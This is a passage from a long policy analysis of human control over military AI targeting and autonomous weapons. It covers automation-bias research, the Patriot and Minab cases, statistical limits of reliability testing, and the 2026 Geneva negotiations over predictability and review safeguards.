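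The army's board of inquiry recommended a reprimand for the officer, who could have aborted the interceptor in flight and did not. Hawley thought this was unfair because the crews in both cases had done what the army had trained them to do. The board also criticised that training. Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, quotes its complaint about "rote drills" and its view that the system was too lethal for "crews trained to such a limited standard". Tests had already shown that Patriot sometimes misclassified aircraft, but the operators' training had not covered this.

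The accident rate depends heavily on the denominator. Two of the eleven American Patriot engagements (18%) hit friendly aircraft. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, noted that coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties during the war and that the coalition had deployed some 60 Patriot units. The units may have observed friendly aircraft millions of times, so even a very rare failure could cause an accident. The board considered Patriot's missile defence a substantial success but still wanted operators to have more control. The largely automatic procedures suited a heavy missile attack, but in Iraq there were over 4,000 friendly flights for every enemy missile engaged. Neither the engagement count nor the sortie count shows how many false alarms the crews caught, which is what an inspector would most want to know.

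On paper, the Pentagon required "positive human control" throughout. Hawley says nobody ever clearly defined it, and developers and users considered the requirement met even if there was little more than a "warm body" at the console. In Hawley's view, an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automatic.

The army later taught crews to question the computer's classifications, but it did not lengthen their training much. In fiscal year 2010, the Pentagon's test office, DOT&E, still found that Patriot was too complex for its operators' capabilities and training. Hawley reported in 2017 that similar mistakes still happened in tests when events did not follow the script. The Air Force had meanwhile taken away the units' authority to fire without its permission, even in self-defence. This added a human check, but ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for a unit to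 ask permission.

### What the experiments measure

Psychologists use the term automation bias for this tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. It can lead people to act on wrong advice (an error of commission) or to do nothing because the machine gave no warning (an error of omission). People also make the opposite mistake, algorithm aversion, when they reject good advice because it comes from a machine. In 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner after rejecting correct information from their ship's combat system, according to *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026). An inspector therefore cannot assume that an officer who often overrules the software is exercising good judgement.

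*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023), the largest experiment in a military setting, tested about 9,000 adults from the general public in nine countries, including China, Japan, Russia and the United States. They had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own side or the enemy, using features such as the shape of its tail. After five practice rounds they did ten more, with either ten or seven seconds to look at a partly hidden aircraft. In most rounds they then received advice and could change their answer. The experimenters randomly varied whether the advice came from an AI or a human analyst, whether the adviser was described as extensively tested or still in testing, and whether the advice was right.

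People with a little knowledge of AI relied on it most. Participants with the least knowledge and experience of AI had an estimated 20% probability of changing their answer after AI advice, compared with 25% for those in the middle and 16% for those with the most. Participants who got every practice round right changed their answer after AI advice 18% of the time, compared with more than 25% for those who got none right.

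These rates measure influence, which is not always bias, because it is sensible to change a wrong answer after good advice. The follow-up by Kahn and colleagues separated the two. In May 2025 they gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. In the easier rounds, where participants could check the answer themselves, cadets switched to wrong AI advice in 3.9% of trials and the comparison group in 9.0%. Those percentages appear to include rounds in which the advice was right. The estimates for rounds with wrong advice alone, adjusted for differences such as age and practice scores, were 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the comparison group.

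The study also reports that both groups rejected correct advice about equally often, in 44.4% of trials for cadets and 45.1% for the public. This finding looks doubtful. The paper says the test covered only rounds in which the AI contradicted the participant's first answer. But 236 cadets doing five easier rounds each, with AI advice in about 44% of them, would produce roughly 520 rounds with advice, and the paper analyses 516. The test therefore seems to have included nearly all the rounds with AI advice, even those in which the AI agreed with the cadet. If so, a cadet who was right from the start and kept the same answer would count as having rejected correct advice.

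The result on wrong advice is more solid and suggests that military education may help, but it does not establish this, because the cadets differed from the public in other ways. They knew more about AI, did better in the practice rounds (77% correct, compared with 52%), and took the test three years later, after chatbots had become common. They were also students looking at pictures in a survey, with no lives at stake. The design could not detect errors of omission.

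The experiments may also understate the problem in the field, because the advice was wrong about half the time. A real targeting system should be right far more often, which makes its mistakes harder to catch, because an officer who has seen 300 correct proposals in a row has little reason to check the next one carefully. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied.

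### Targeting software in Gaza and Iran

Armed forces now use decision-support systems on a scale that makes this a practical concern. According to Kahn and colleagues, the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps used the American system, Maven, to match the performance of the 2003 Iraq war's targeting cell with twenty people instead of more than two thousand. Some of the labour saved may have been checking.

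In Gaza, Israel has used two such systems, Gospel and Lavender, to recommend targets and search databases of suspected combatants. Accounts differ on how carefully people checked the output. In April 2024 the Israeli outlet +972 Magazine, citing unnamed intelligence officers, reported that early in the war reviewers often spent about twenty seconds on a person Lavender had marked. The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants, called such systems tools for analysts, and said analysts had to examine each target independently. Kahn and colleagues think the reports of decisions within seconds were probably wrong. Relying on a *Washington Post* investigation, they attribute the results to the level of confidence commanders chose to accept.

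That explanation would place the human decision earlier, with whoever set the confidence level. That is a real and important decision, because a lower level puts more people on the list. But it is a decision about a category, and it does not show whether anyone checked that a particular person belonged in it.

The most serious case in the war on Iran is the strike on a primary school in Minab on 28 February 2026. A UN mission reported 157 deaths and found grounds to believe the American strike was a war crime, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). The Yeshiva World's *Targeting Overhaul* (2026) noted that the US military had not officially acknowledged responsibility.

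AI's role is much less certain than the deaths. EconoTimes cites a Bloomberg report that Maven recommended the school site as a target. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026) describes press reports, based on accounts from US officials, that blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. Outlook India reports that Palantir, which makes Maven, says there is no evidence that its software was at fault. The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November.

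David Petraeus, a retired US general, said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision. He was outside the operation, and even if he was right, a human decision would be weak evidence of human control. If the intelligence was out of date, an officer could have checked the proposal conscientiously, found that it agreed with the database, and approved an attack on a school. The officer's control would depend on having newer information, such as a recent photograph, and time to look at it. In *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026), a Ukrainian drone developer describes the strike as exposing a familiar danger of semi-autonomous warfare.

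The Yeshiva World reports that US Central Command has since tightened its targeting procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence. A second program could well catch stale records that a tired analyst would miss, but it will not help if it draws on the same records as the first.

Supporters of AI targeting expect it to reduce civilian deaths by making strikes more accurate. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, found that civilian harm rose when the American military introduced the technology in Somalia, and found no evidence that AI had reduced it. The timing alone does not show that AI targeting caused the increase, since a change in the number of strikes or the rules for them could have the same effect. But a government that cites accuracy as a reason for lighter human review should be able to show that accuracy has improved.

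### A thousand targets in a day

Newsweek reports that Maven helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. A single reviewer working all 24 hours would have had about 86 seconds for each of 1,000 targets. Ten reviewers dividing the list would have had a little over 14 minutes per target, or less than five minutes if each worked an eight-hour shift.

Rejections also take time. If reviewers reject half of what the software proposes, they must examine 2,000 proposals to approve 1,000, and ten people working around the clock have about seven minutes for each. Reviewers therefore have a reason to approve when their headquarters needs a fixed number of targets by morning.

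The calculation does not show how long anyone spent on a target in Iran, because planners may have examined many of the first day's targets weeks earlier and the number of reviewers is not public. Fourteen minutes may also be enough time to check a missile launcher in the desert but far too little for a building in a town. An inspector can use the calculation to decide what to ask for, starting with the number of reviewers, their shifts and the date of each earlier check.

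None of this would bring Maven under the definition that the Geneva group adopted in September 2026, which requires that no human operator intervenes. When software proposes a building and an officer approves it, a human has intervened, whether the officer spent an hour on the decision or two seconds. The definition sets no standard for how well the officer must review the target. The weapon may also be an ordinary missile that flies to the coordinates it receives without identifying anything itself.

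An officer can therefore contribute less to such a strike than a commander contributes to a strike by a radar-hunting drone. The commander has at least chosen the area, the time and the type of target, while the officer may have chosen nothing if the software found the building, ranked it and supplied all the evidence on the screen.

A separate rule on how people review targets would solve this better than stretching the definition to cover all targeting software, since most of that software only helps people do their work. The *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, which nearly 60 countries had endorsed by October 2024, partly addresses this. Kahn and colleagues quote its provision that states should train personnel who use military AI, or approve its use, to understand its limits and "mitigate the risk of automation bias". But the declaration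 is not binding, and training is only one of the things the Patriot crews lacked.

### Green's case against relying on oversight

Civilian governments have faced the same problem with software that helps decide matters such as welfare and bail. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Ben Green (2021) examined 41 policies that require people to oversee such systems. Green found that the policies assume people can do this effectively, although the evidence suggests they often cannot. The policies therefore give a false sense of security, which makes it easier for agencies to adopt faulty or controversial algorithms, and for agencies and vendors to avoid responsibility for the resulting harm.

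Green proposes institutional oversight instead. An agency would have to justify using the algorithm at all and show evidence that the planned human oversight works. The public would then have a chance to review and approve the case before the agency could adopt the algorithm.

Green's point is that adding an imperfect reviewer may not reduce bad decisions, because officials may approve less accurate software when they know someone will check it. If everything else stays the same, a reviewer who catches three errors in ten prevents three bad decisions. But suppose a ministry would accept software with a 10% error rate if a person reviewed its proposals, and would otherwise require a rate below 5%. If the reviewer catches 30% of the errors, 70 of every 1,000 proposals lead to wrong decisions. Under the stricter rule with no reviewer, there would be fewer than 50.

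The West Point study is more encouraging, because it suggests that some people resist bad advice much better than others and that training may be part of the reason. This weakens any claim that human oversight is bound to fail. The study also fits Green's demand for evidence, since an army could run a similar test on its own reviewers with its own software. The Patriot case supports Green more directly, because the requirement for positive human control reassured officials for years while the US Army reduced its crews' training and experience.

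Green's proposal also needs some changes for use in war. Public review before adoption is difficult when the software is secret. IHL places duties on the people who plan and decide on attacks, so a committee's approval of the software cannot replace their judgement about a particular target. An armed force would need both the institutional check and a reviewer able to make that judgement.

### Signs that an inspector can look for

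Foreign inspectors are unlikely to see targeting logs in wartime, so an armed force's own lawyers, auditors and test offices would do most of this checking. They could look for four signs of real control.

| Sign | Evidence to request | How it can mislead |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Time | How long each reviewer spent on each target, and how many people were on shift | A file can stay open while nobody reads it; a target that someone checked last week may need only a minute |
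| Independent information | Sources the reviewer consulted that the software had not used, with their dates | Two reports may rest on the same old photograph |
| Rejection rate | The share of proposals that reviewers turned down, and why | Accurate software leaves little to reject; a quota encourages arbitrary rejections |
| Power to stop | Drills and real cases in which someone halted an attack, and what happened to that person afterwards | A person may have the authority to stop an attack but not know that one has begun |

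The two Patriot accidents show why no single sign is enough to show that a human is in control. The crew that shot down the Tornado had a minute and the power to hold fire, but almost no independent information. Before the F/A-18 was hit, commanders had allowed more time and added a way to hold back the launchers, but the officer in charge inadvertently undid both safeguards with an order.

The rejection rate is the easiest of these numbers to collect, but probably also the easiest to misread. Suppose the software proposes 1,000 targets and 50 of them are wrong. A careless reviewer who rejects 5% at random will reject 50 proposals, of which only two or three are wrong on average. A careful reviewer who catches 40 of the wrong ones and approves everything else rejects only 4%. The careless reviewer's higher rejection rate makes them look slightly more independent, but they approve 47 or 48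 wrong targets on average, while the careful reviewer approves 10.

A better test is to plant errors. In an exercise, the test office adds false targets to the list, such as a school that an old database still records as a barracks, and counts how many the reviewers catch. Airport security services similarly project images of weapons onto X-ray screens. The exercise directly measures whether reviewers would stop a wrong proposal. Testers can also remove a warning that the software should have given, to check whether reviewers catch omissions.

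If reviewers catch all 20 planted false targets, the test office can be 95% confident only that their true catch rate is above about 86%. For the same confidence that the rate is above 95%, reviewers would have to catch about 60 without a miss. Even then, the result applies only to the kinds of error the testers planted and to reviewers working at the pace of the test. If reviewers had 14 minutes per target in the test but would have 86 seconds in a war, the test office should repeat the test at the faster pace.

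## Setting a standard of predictability

A test office can measure a weapon's error rate much as it measures a human reviewer's, by presenting many targets and counting the mistakes. It then has to decide how many mistakes are too many, a question the Geneva talks never settled. Most delegations that spoke on the subject wanted autonomous weapons to be predictable, but they used the word for three different properties, and the report they adopted in September 2026 omits the word.

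### Repetition, understanding and foreseeable effects

A weapon is repeatable if it behaves the same way whenever the conditions are the same. Engineers usually call this reliability and can measure it on a test range. Understanding a weapon depends on the person as well as the machine, since a programmer may be able to explain behavior that baffles the officer who launched the weapon. To foresee the weapon's effects, the officer has to know before an attack, at least roughly, what it will hit in a particular place and what harm will follow, which requires knowing the place as well as the weapon.

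A weapon can have one of these properties without the others. An anti-vehicle mine is repeatable and easy to understand, but the soldiers who bury it in a road cannot foresee whether a tank or a bus will set it off. An image recognizer built on a neural network may give the same answer to the same picture every time, even though nobody can explain why. A drone that picks its search route at random flies differently each time, but its commander can foresee the effects well enough if enemy radars are the only things in the area that match its target profile.

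Arthur Holland Michel's *The Black Box, Unlocked* (2020), written for UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, treats predictability and understandability as related but separate qualities. UNIDIR's *Mystery Machines*, which introduces the study, noted that it was unclear how to measure or enforce an appropriate threshold for either. *Through a Glass, Darkly*, a paper on military AI, instead lists both as dimensions of transparency, along with explainability and reliability. Transparency is a convenient heading for a policy, but an engineer testing for it needs to know which of these qualities to measure.

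The law of attack deals mainly with effects. In principle, a commander could be satisfied before launch that every strike will be lawful, as the ICRC's December 2025 position paper demands, even if nobody can explain how the machine reaches its decisions. The Lieber Institute's *AI, the Box, and the Black* (2026) asks whether a process nobody can explain can count as discriminating between targets. If tests in realistic conditions show that the machine separates launchers from trucks, it discriminates in the ordinary sense.

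But people need some understanding of how a system works to know whether its tests were realistic. Suppose engineers trained a recognizer on photographs in which every launcher stood on sand. It may have learned to respond to the sand instead of the launcher. It would then pass every test in the desert and fail in a town, and only someone who knew what it was responding to would expect the failure.

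### Banning an attack or regulating the machine

The 2026 drafts contained two rules on predictability. One was paragraph 32, which in the GGE on LAWS's December 2025 wording prohibited using these weapons "if their effects in attack cannot be anticipated and limited" as IHL requires in the circumstances. Additional Protocol I already classes an attack as indiscriminate if the attacker uses a weapon whose effects cannot be limited as the protocol requires. The word "anticipated" makes explicit that the attacker must also know in advance what those effects are likely to be.

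How much the attacker must foresee depends on what counts as an effect. The commander of the radar drone cannot predict which radar it will hit. If paragraph 32 required such a prediction, it would ban every attack in which a weapon selects its own target, and the rest of the text would have nothing to regulate. The reference to IHL supports a less demanding reading, in which the commander must foresee enough to apply the rules on distinction, proportionality and precautions. That means knowing what kinds of object the drone might strike and who is likely to be near them.

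Draft paragraph 39(c) dealt with the weapon itself. According to the ICRC, the July 2026 version required the functions of identifying, selecting and engaging targets to be adequately predictable and reliable, and also covered traceability and explainability. The paragraph was in a list of measures that states "should" take during a weapon's life, so it was weaker in form than a prohibition. It would also have applied much earlier, when a ministry is developing or buying the weapon and can still reject it.

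The ICRC wanted to keep both, arguing that together they put the existing ban on indiscriminate weapons and attacks into practice. Each covers cases that the other misses. An erratic drone might satisfy paragraph 32 if it is launched over a stretch of sea where the only vessel is an enemy warship, but no ministry should buy it. A very reliable drone can still be unlawful to use in a crowded place.

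A speaker for Utrecht University and the Asia-Pacific Institute for Law and Security told the group on 2 September that it could keep the substance of 39(c) without the four words. In the United Nations transcript, the speaker points out that anticipating a weapon's effects already means predicting them, so paragraph 32 covers predictability. Reliability falls under the paragraphs on testing and biased data, and explainability falls under the duty to make sure that people understand the weapon. Only traceability was not properly covered elsewhere. The speaker proposed a sentence saying that states should keep records, such as operational logs, that let them review how a weapon functioned. This was one of the most practical ideas in the debate, because an auditor can check whether logs exist far more easily than whether a weapon is "traceable".

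### How four words left the text

All four words were missing from the December 2025 text. In March 2026 Stop Killer Robots' *Box IV* (2026) asked the group to restore them, and they were back by July. On 3 September a speaker from Nottingham University offered definitions. The table gives these in shortened form from the United Nations transcript, with a question that each would raise about the radar drone.

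| Word | Proposed meaning | Question about the drone | Draft of 3 September |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reliable | Probability of correct function and of the anticipated effects | How often does it dive on the wrong kind of signal? | Kept, with "adequately" |
| Predictable | People can anticipate its behaviour in foreseeable conditions | What will it do if two radars transmit at once? | Kept, with no qualifier |
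| Explainable | People can understand its inputs, outputs and behaviour | Why did it choose one radar over the other? | Removed |
| Traceable | People can record and reconstruct what it did | Can investigators reconstruct the dive afterwards? | Kept |

Much of the argument was about how to qualify the terms. Australia, France, Japan and Singapore wanted to put "adequately" or "sufficiently" in front of them. Australia argued that a weapon needs to be predictable and explainable enough to inform human judgement and keep its effects within IHL. Türkiye said that nobody can guarantee absolute predictability for a system that learns, or for any complex system, including a human operator. Pakistan wanted to keep "predictable" and "traceable", but replied that it was not asking for absolute predictability and would consider any qualifier.

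The British delegation thought the group had misunderstood "traceable". Engineers use the word for the ability to reconstruct a system's data and decision logic, but some delegations took it to mean tracing a weapon back to an accountable person. The United Kingdom suggested keeping only "explainable". The chair's next draft instead kept "traceable" and dropped "explainable", which disappointed Chile, Pakistan, Peru and Stop Killer Robots, among others.

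The United States and Israel wanted to delete the whole clause. Israel said it was unclear what standards the terms set or how they related to IHL. The United States had a similar concern about the terminology but said it was willing to work with the concepts if the text tied them to the purpose of complying with IHL. Ireland and Pakistan were open to that. Switzerland asked how an armed force could comply with IHL, for example in assessing collateral damage, if it could not predict what its weapons would do. With a day left, a compromise that combined a qualifier with a stated purpose looked possible.

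The talks did not set a standard of predictability. *US and Russia Led Efforts to Drop 'Human Review Safeguards' from UN* (Yu, 2026) summarises a *Washington Post* report that American and Russian diplomats removed the requirement for "predictable and reliable" operation during the last fifteen hours. *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款* (Tan, 2026), an account of the same report by China's state news agency Xinhua, adds that the *Post* relied on documents and three people with knowledge of the talks. The diplomats made the changes in a closed meeting without cameras or civil society observers. The two governments had each brought roughly ten lawyers, and smaller delegations struggled to keep up with the edits.

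The public record supports part of this account. The United States had asked for the deletion in open session the day before. Russia's only comment on paragraph 39 in that session was a request to shorten the sentence on testing, so the evidence that it helped remove the two words comes from the *Post*'s sources. The summaries by Yu and Tan also leave out Israel, which had openly supported the deletion.

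The United States probably objected more to the words as an international standard than to the engineering behind them. The Pentagon's own 2023 directive requires tests to show that a weapon works as anticipated in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts. This requirement may change, because President Trump ordered an update of the directive in June 2026. The update was due within 90 days, but the government had not published it by late September.

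A requirement about understanding remained. Presenting the report a week later, the chair said that its measures for reducing risk rest on a requirement that the use and anticipated effects of the weapons "can be understood", according to the United Nations transcript. Until the final week, the text had called on states to ensure that the people concerned do understand them. The chair told delegations that he changed this because understanding "is difficult to ensure", according to the United Nations transcript of 3 September. The new wording is easier to comply with but protects less, because a ministry could satisfy it with a thorough manual even if the commander never read it.

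It is unclear from the transcripts whether paragraph 32 kept its wording. The United States had technical concerns about it and wanted significant edits. Russia wanted the bans to say "must not be used" instead of "it is prohibited", and wanted to add a 2019 passage on considering risks, such as civilian casualties and loss of control, from design to deployment. Norway, Switzerland, Cuba, Austria and others defended "prohibited" as the natural language of a two-tier approach. By the evening of 4 September, the later paragraphs' numbers had each dropped by one, so the group had cut or merged something. Türkiye then listed paragraphs 31 and 32 among those that use "must", according to the United Nations transcript, which would fit Russia's proposal. Whatever the final wording, states still have to obey the older ban on attacks whose effects they cannot limit.

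### What 300 successful trials prove

If the group had kept "adequately reliable", a ministry would have to show that its weapon met the standard, and the natural way to do so would be to test it repeatedly.

If testers run the radar drone 300 times and it never dives on the wrong object, they cannot conclude that it never will. A drone with a true failure rate of 1% would still have about a 5% chance (0.99^300) of passing all 300 trials. The testers can therefore be 95% confident only that the failure rate is below about 1%. When a test produces no failures, dividing three by the number of trials gives a quick estimate of this upper limit. The same arithmetic limited how much a test with twenty planted targets could show about a human reviewer.

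The shortcut also shows how quickly the number of trials grows as the standard gets stricter. To establish with the same confidence that the drone fails less than once in 10,000 attempts, testers need about 30,000 trials without a failure. At ten trials a day, that takes more than eight years. A single failure in 300 trials raises the upper bound to about 1.6%, and the testers would need roughly 475 trials in total, with no further failure, to bring it back to 1%.

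These figures assume that the trials are independent. If the testers flew the drone thirty times over each of ten landscapes, and the landscape determines whether it succeeds, they have in effect run ten trials, and the upper bound is about 26%. A manufacturer could report the same 300 successes whether or not the trials were independent, so a reviewer should ask how many different situations were tested before asking how many trials were run.

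The bound also applies only to conditions like those in the tests, so a debate in the final week about the wording of the paragraph on testing had some practical importance. Mexico and Ukraine wanted simulations to be "realistic". The speaker for Utrecht University objected to the removal of "variable", since a state could then test a weapon in a narrow range of settings that did not resemble its actual use. She or he suggested "representative and anticipated" environments instead. The United Kingdom wanted simulations only "when necessary", because other evidence may be enough.

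A computer can simulate 30,000 trials overnight, but the results show only how often the drone fails in the simulator. Stop Killer Robots warned in March that realistic simulations can indicate the behavior of only simpler, deterministic weapons. The warning is sound, but a weapon can be deterministic and still be hard to predict from simulations. A neural network that no longer learns can be fully deterministic, yet it may meet an endless variety of scenes, and an enemy who has studied the weapon will try to produce the ones that the testers left out.

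### The same recognizer in two places

Even a perfectly measured error rate does not show whether an attack will be lawful. For example, a loitering weapon might use a camera to search for missile launchers, recognizing 95% of them but mistaking 1% of civilian trucks for launchers.

Its user sends it over an industrial district that contains 20 launchers and 2,000 trucks. On average, it will correctly match 19 launchers and wrongly match 20 trucks. More than half of its matches will be wrong, so if it attacks the first match it finds, it is slightly more likely to hit a civilian truck than a launcher. Over countryside with 20 launchers and 100 trucks, the same weapon will on average match 19 launchers and only one truck, so about 95% of its matches will be correct.

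| | Industrial district | Countryside |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Launchers present | 20 | 20 |
| Trucks present | 2,000 | 100 |
| Launchers matched | 19 | 19 |
| Trucks matched by mistake | 20 | 1 |
| Share of matches that are launchers | 49% | 95% |

The machine's behavior is equally repeatable in both places, and its engineers understand it equally well. Only the foreseeable effects differ. Using it in the industrial district would be very hard to reconcile with the duty of distinction, while using it in the countryside might be lawful if the commander takes feasible precautions and the expected harm is not excessive. The outcome under paragraph 32 can differ between the two places because it depends on the circumstances of use, whereas a rule based only on the machine's functions must treat both the same. Patriot crews faced the same imbalance in 2003, with friendly aircraft in place of trucks.

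A better recognizer would help. To produce only one false match among 2,000 trucks, it would have to misread no more than 0.05% of them. To be 95% confident of that, testers would need to see it classify about 6,000 different trucks without a mistake. This is feasible with photographs, but much harder with trucks that are covered in tarpaulins, loaded with pipes or parked under trees, as many in an industrial district will be.

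### Systems that change during a mission

All of this assumes that the weapon in the field is the one the engineers tested, which stops being true if it keeps learning. Suppose the launcher-hunting weapon adjusts its recognizer in flight, using the vehicles it has seen so far, and its error rate on trucks rises from 1% to 2%. In the industrial district, the expected number of false matches doubles to 40. The 300 successful trials were run on the old version of the software, and nobody has tested the new one.

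The clause on mission parameters, paragraph 36(d) of the final report, partly addresses this. Its December 2025 version mentioned real-time machine learning. The clause restricts "material" changes, and the chair's choice of that word should suit the lawyers who review weapons because they are more used to that standard, as the United Kingdom had argued about a similar paragraph.

The clause clearly covers a weapon that extends its own search area or adds buses to its list of targets, but it may not cover the change in the recognizer. The search area, the time limit and the instruction to attack launchers are unchanged, but the weapon now treats more objects as launchers. A government could say that the mission parameters have not changed. A stricter reader would reply that the target profile is itself a parameter and that the weapon has changed it. Drafters could avoid this dispute by prohibiting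 any change during a mission to the software that identifies and selects targets.

That rule would make weapons easier to deceive because they could not adapt, and an enemy who discovered a gap in a weapon's target recognition could exploit it until the next update. Some adaptations are harmless, such as correcting for a damaged wing or finding a route around bad weather. A ban limited to the targeting software would allow these, and engineers could still use the weapon's recordings to improve it between missions.

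They would then have to test the improved version. Draft paragraph 38(b) was meant to ensure this by calling for a new review whenever a modification materially affected a weapon's targeting functions or anticipated effects. The United States said it could not accept the paragraph, and Russia wanted to delete it as redundant. Brazil considered it "absolutely central" and recalled an earlier American suggestion to tie the review to changes in the circumstances in which a weapon can lawfully be used. That wording would suit the launcher-hunting weapon, because an update that doubles the error rate may leave it lawful in the countryside, but it reduces the number of places where anyone should use it.

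Human authorisation is not a complete safeguard either. Türkiye reads paragraph 36(d) as allowing a person to authorise functions in advance. On that reading, if the authorisation can include permission to learn, a commander could approve future changes without knowing what they will be. The approval would be genuine, but the commander would have no test results to base it on.

### Why the drafts contain no number

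In the September debates on the clause, delegations proposed adverbs and definitions but no figures, and no state appears to have proposed any elsewhere. Israel complained that the terms set no precise standard but did not suggest one. Supporters were trying to keep the terms in a text that any government could block, and a figure would have given opponents one more thing to reject.

There are also better reasons to leave a number out of a treaty. As the recognizer example shows, an error rate has little legal meaning until someone specifies where the weapon will be used. IHL does not quantify its standards, and no treaty defines how many civilian deaths are "excessive". Armed forces also keep performance data secret, partly because an enemy who knows the conditions in which a weapon fails can create them. Finally, if a treaty did set a number, a government whose weapon passed at 1% might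 stop looking for ways to reach 0.1%, or might cite the certificate to defend an attack in a place where 1% was far too high.

Still, the case for numerical standards is stronger than the lack of discussion in Geneva suggests. The word "adequately" lets each ministry decide privately what is adequate, and nobody can show that it decided badly. To meet a numerical standard, a ministry would have to say what it counted and under what conditions. The convention's amended protocol on mines, adopted in 1996, already sets numerical limits for anti-personnel mines scattered by aircraft or artillery. No more than 10% may fail to self-destruct within 30 days, and no more than one in a thousand may still work as a mine after 120 days.

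Those limits work because the failure is the same everywhere. A mine that is still live after 120 days has failed whether it lies in a field or a street, and a manufacturer can test 3,000 mines of that type. Drafters could set similar limits for some functions of an autonomous weapon, such as a maximum rate at which weapons leave their assigned area, keep searching after their time limit or fail to abort when ordered. They could not sensibly set a limit for hitting the wrong target, because that rate depends on what else is in the area.

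The drafts relied on practical limits to address that danger, and these limits were also among the measures for human control. In the example, a limit on area lets the commander exclude the industrial district. A time limit reduces the number of trucks that drive into the area during the search. If 500 more arrive every hour, a two-hour search exposes another 1,000 trucks to the recognizer and adds about ten false matches. A restriction on the type of target can reduce the error rate, for instance if the weapon may attack only vehicles that are also transmitting a military radar signal. A cap of four strikes would keep the expected number of trucks hit to about two, although it would not improve the odds for any single strike.

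Commanders can set limits on area or time without revealing how well the weapon performs, and a court can check those limits afterwards. But such a limit can substitute for an error rate only if someone has worked out what the area contains.

A drafter could close much of this gap without putting a number in the treaty. The treaty would require each state to set its own maximum for the expected share of wrong matches, record it in the legal review, and have commanders estimate that share for the area and period of each mission. For the launcher-hunting weapon, a commander would need only the two tested error rates and a rough count of launchers and trucks. If the commander has no idea how many trucks are in the area, nobody has anticipated the effects of the attack.

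## Telling a dispute over words from a dispute over rules

Such a clause would have needed the agreement of the governments that took "predictable" and "reliable" out of the September text. Better drafting could have won them over only if they objected to the wording. There are three common explanations for the deadlock: the concepts are unclear, powerful states do not want binding limits, or the consensus rule lets a few governments block the rest. All three may be partly true, but each has a different remedy. If the concepts are unclear, negotiators need to work on definitions, but that work would not persuade a government that wants no limits. If the consensus rule is the obstacle, the remedy is to take the treaty to a forum that decides by vote.

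### What each explanation predicts

If unclear concepts were holding up the talks, we would expect governments to have moved towards a treaty mandate once they had agreed on a definition, and any remaining objections to have been about terms such as "control" or "target".

If some powerful states simply did not want to be bound, we would expect them to have accepted terms that committed them to nothing and resisted wording that seemed to impose a duty. We would also expect their positions to have shifted with their domestic politics, whether or not the terms had become clearer.

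If the consensus rule was decisive, a large majority should have wanted a mandate and should have prevailed easily wherever states vote. In Geneva, that majority should have weakened its text until the last objector accepted it. But the rule can explain only why an objection was so powerful, not why a government objected.

### What governments cut in September

A majority of the countries at the meeting supported the draft report on 4 September, the last day of the session, according to the Reuters story *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome* (Le Poidevin, 2026). Two diplomatic sources said that the United States and Russia had proposed late changes and deletions. A senior diplomat said that the American position had hardened over the previous six months. Washington had also formally asked at least six countries to back its position on the text.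 One diplomat took this as a sign that the United States wanted an agreement. That is plausible, because a government that wanted no report could have withheld its consent without lobbying anyone.

That afternoon the chair suggested that delegations "stop the clock" and return at half past seven, according to the United Nations transcript. Stopping the clock is a diplomatic custom that lets a session run past midnight but still officially end on its last scheduled day. This probably explains why the chair dates the adoption to Friday, while *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026), an AFP story in Arab News, dates it to Saturday.

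According to the *Washington Post* report that Tan summarises, American and Russian diplomats also had language removed from the text in its final hours, including passages on ethical considerations and on human review of AI-identified targets before a strike. IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026), based on the same report, says the two governments forced these removals.

Statements at the preparatory meeting a week later confirm several of the losses but do not show who caused them. In the United Nations transcript, Ireland regrets the removal of ethical perspectives and of legal reviews for modified systems. The limit on a weapon changing its own mission parameters also seems to have been removed. Türkiye was still interpreting paragraph 36(d) on the afternoon of 4 September, but Norway later said that human authorisation of material changes was not in the final text,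 and France also listed limits on such changes as missing.

The report kept the definition, the statement that IHL applies, the principle that control and human judgement are necessary, and a few basic measures to support that principle. Most of the deleted passages would have given ministries tasks to carry out or auditors something to check. The ICRC told the preparatory meeting that the report recalls general principles of IHL but does not turn them into operational guidance. This is roughly what one would expect if some governments were willing to agree on common terms but not to accept new duties.

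Unclear concepts probably explain some of the cuts. Delegations used "traceable" in two senses, and the United States said the group had needed more time to work out when a modified weapon should be reviewed again. But Tan also reports that the Pentagon's 2023 directive has provisions similar to several that the diplomats removed, so American officials presumably understood them.

### From "negotiate" to "elaborate"

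Over the next two months, governments put forward very different plans for what should follow. The seven states leading the treaty camp, among them Austria and Brazil, wanted twenty-five days of negotiations and a draft protocol, all in 2027. According to *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks* (Løvold, 2026), their proposal specified no prohibitions or restrictions. Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador due to chair the responsible committee at the Review Conference, proposed a slower timetable, with fifteen days of negotiation in 2027 and fifteen in 2028 (Løvold, 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*). The experts had also spent thirty days on their report, over three years.

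The United States had said at the preparatory meeting that it wanted a mandate of several years with more sessions each year, subgroups for legal and technical questions, and voluntary exchanges about national practice. It did not ask for negotiations. Belgium, France, Germany and Singapore circulated a paper of options, one of which was to continue the existing deliberations. Brazil called that option unacceptable. Panama suggested that if the new mandate resembled the old one, the group should meet for no more than five days.

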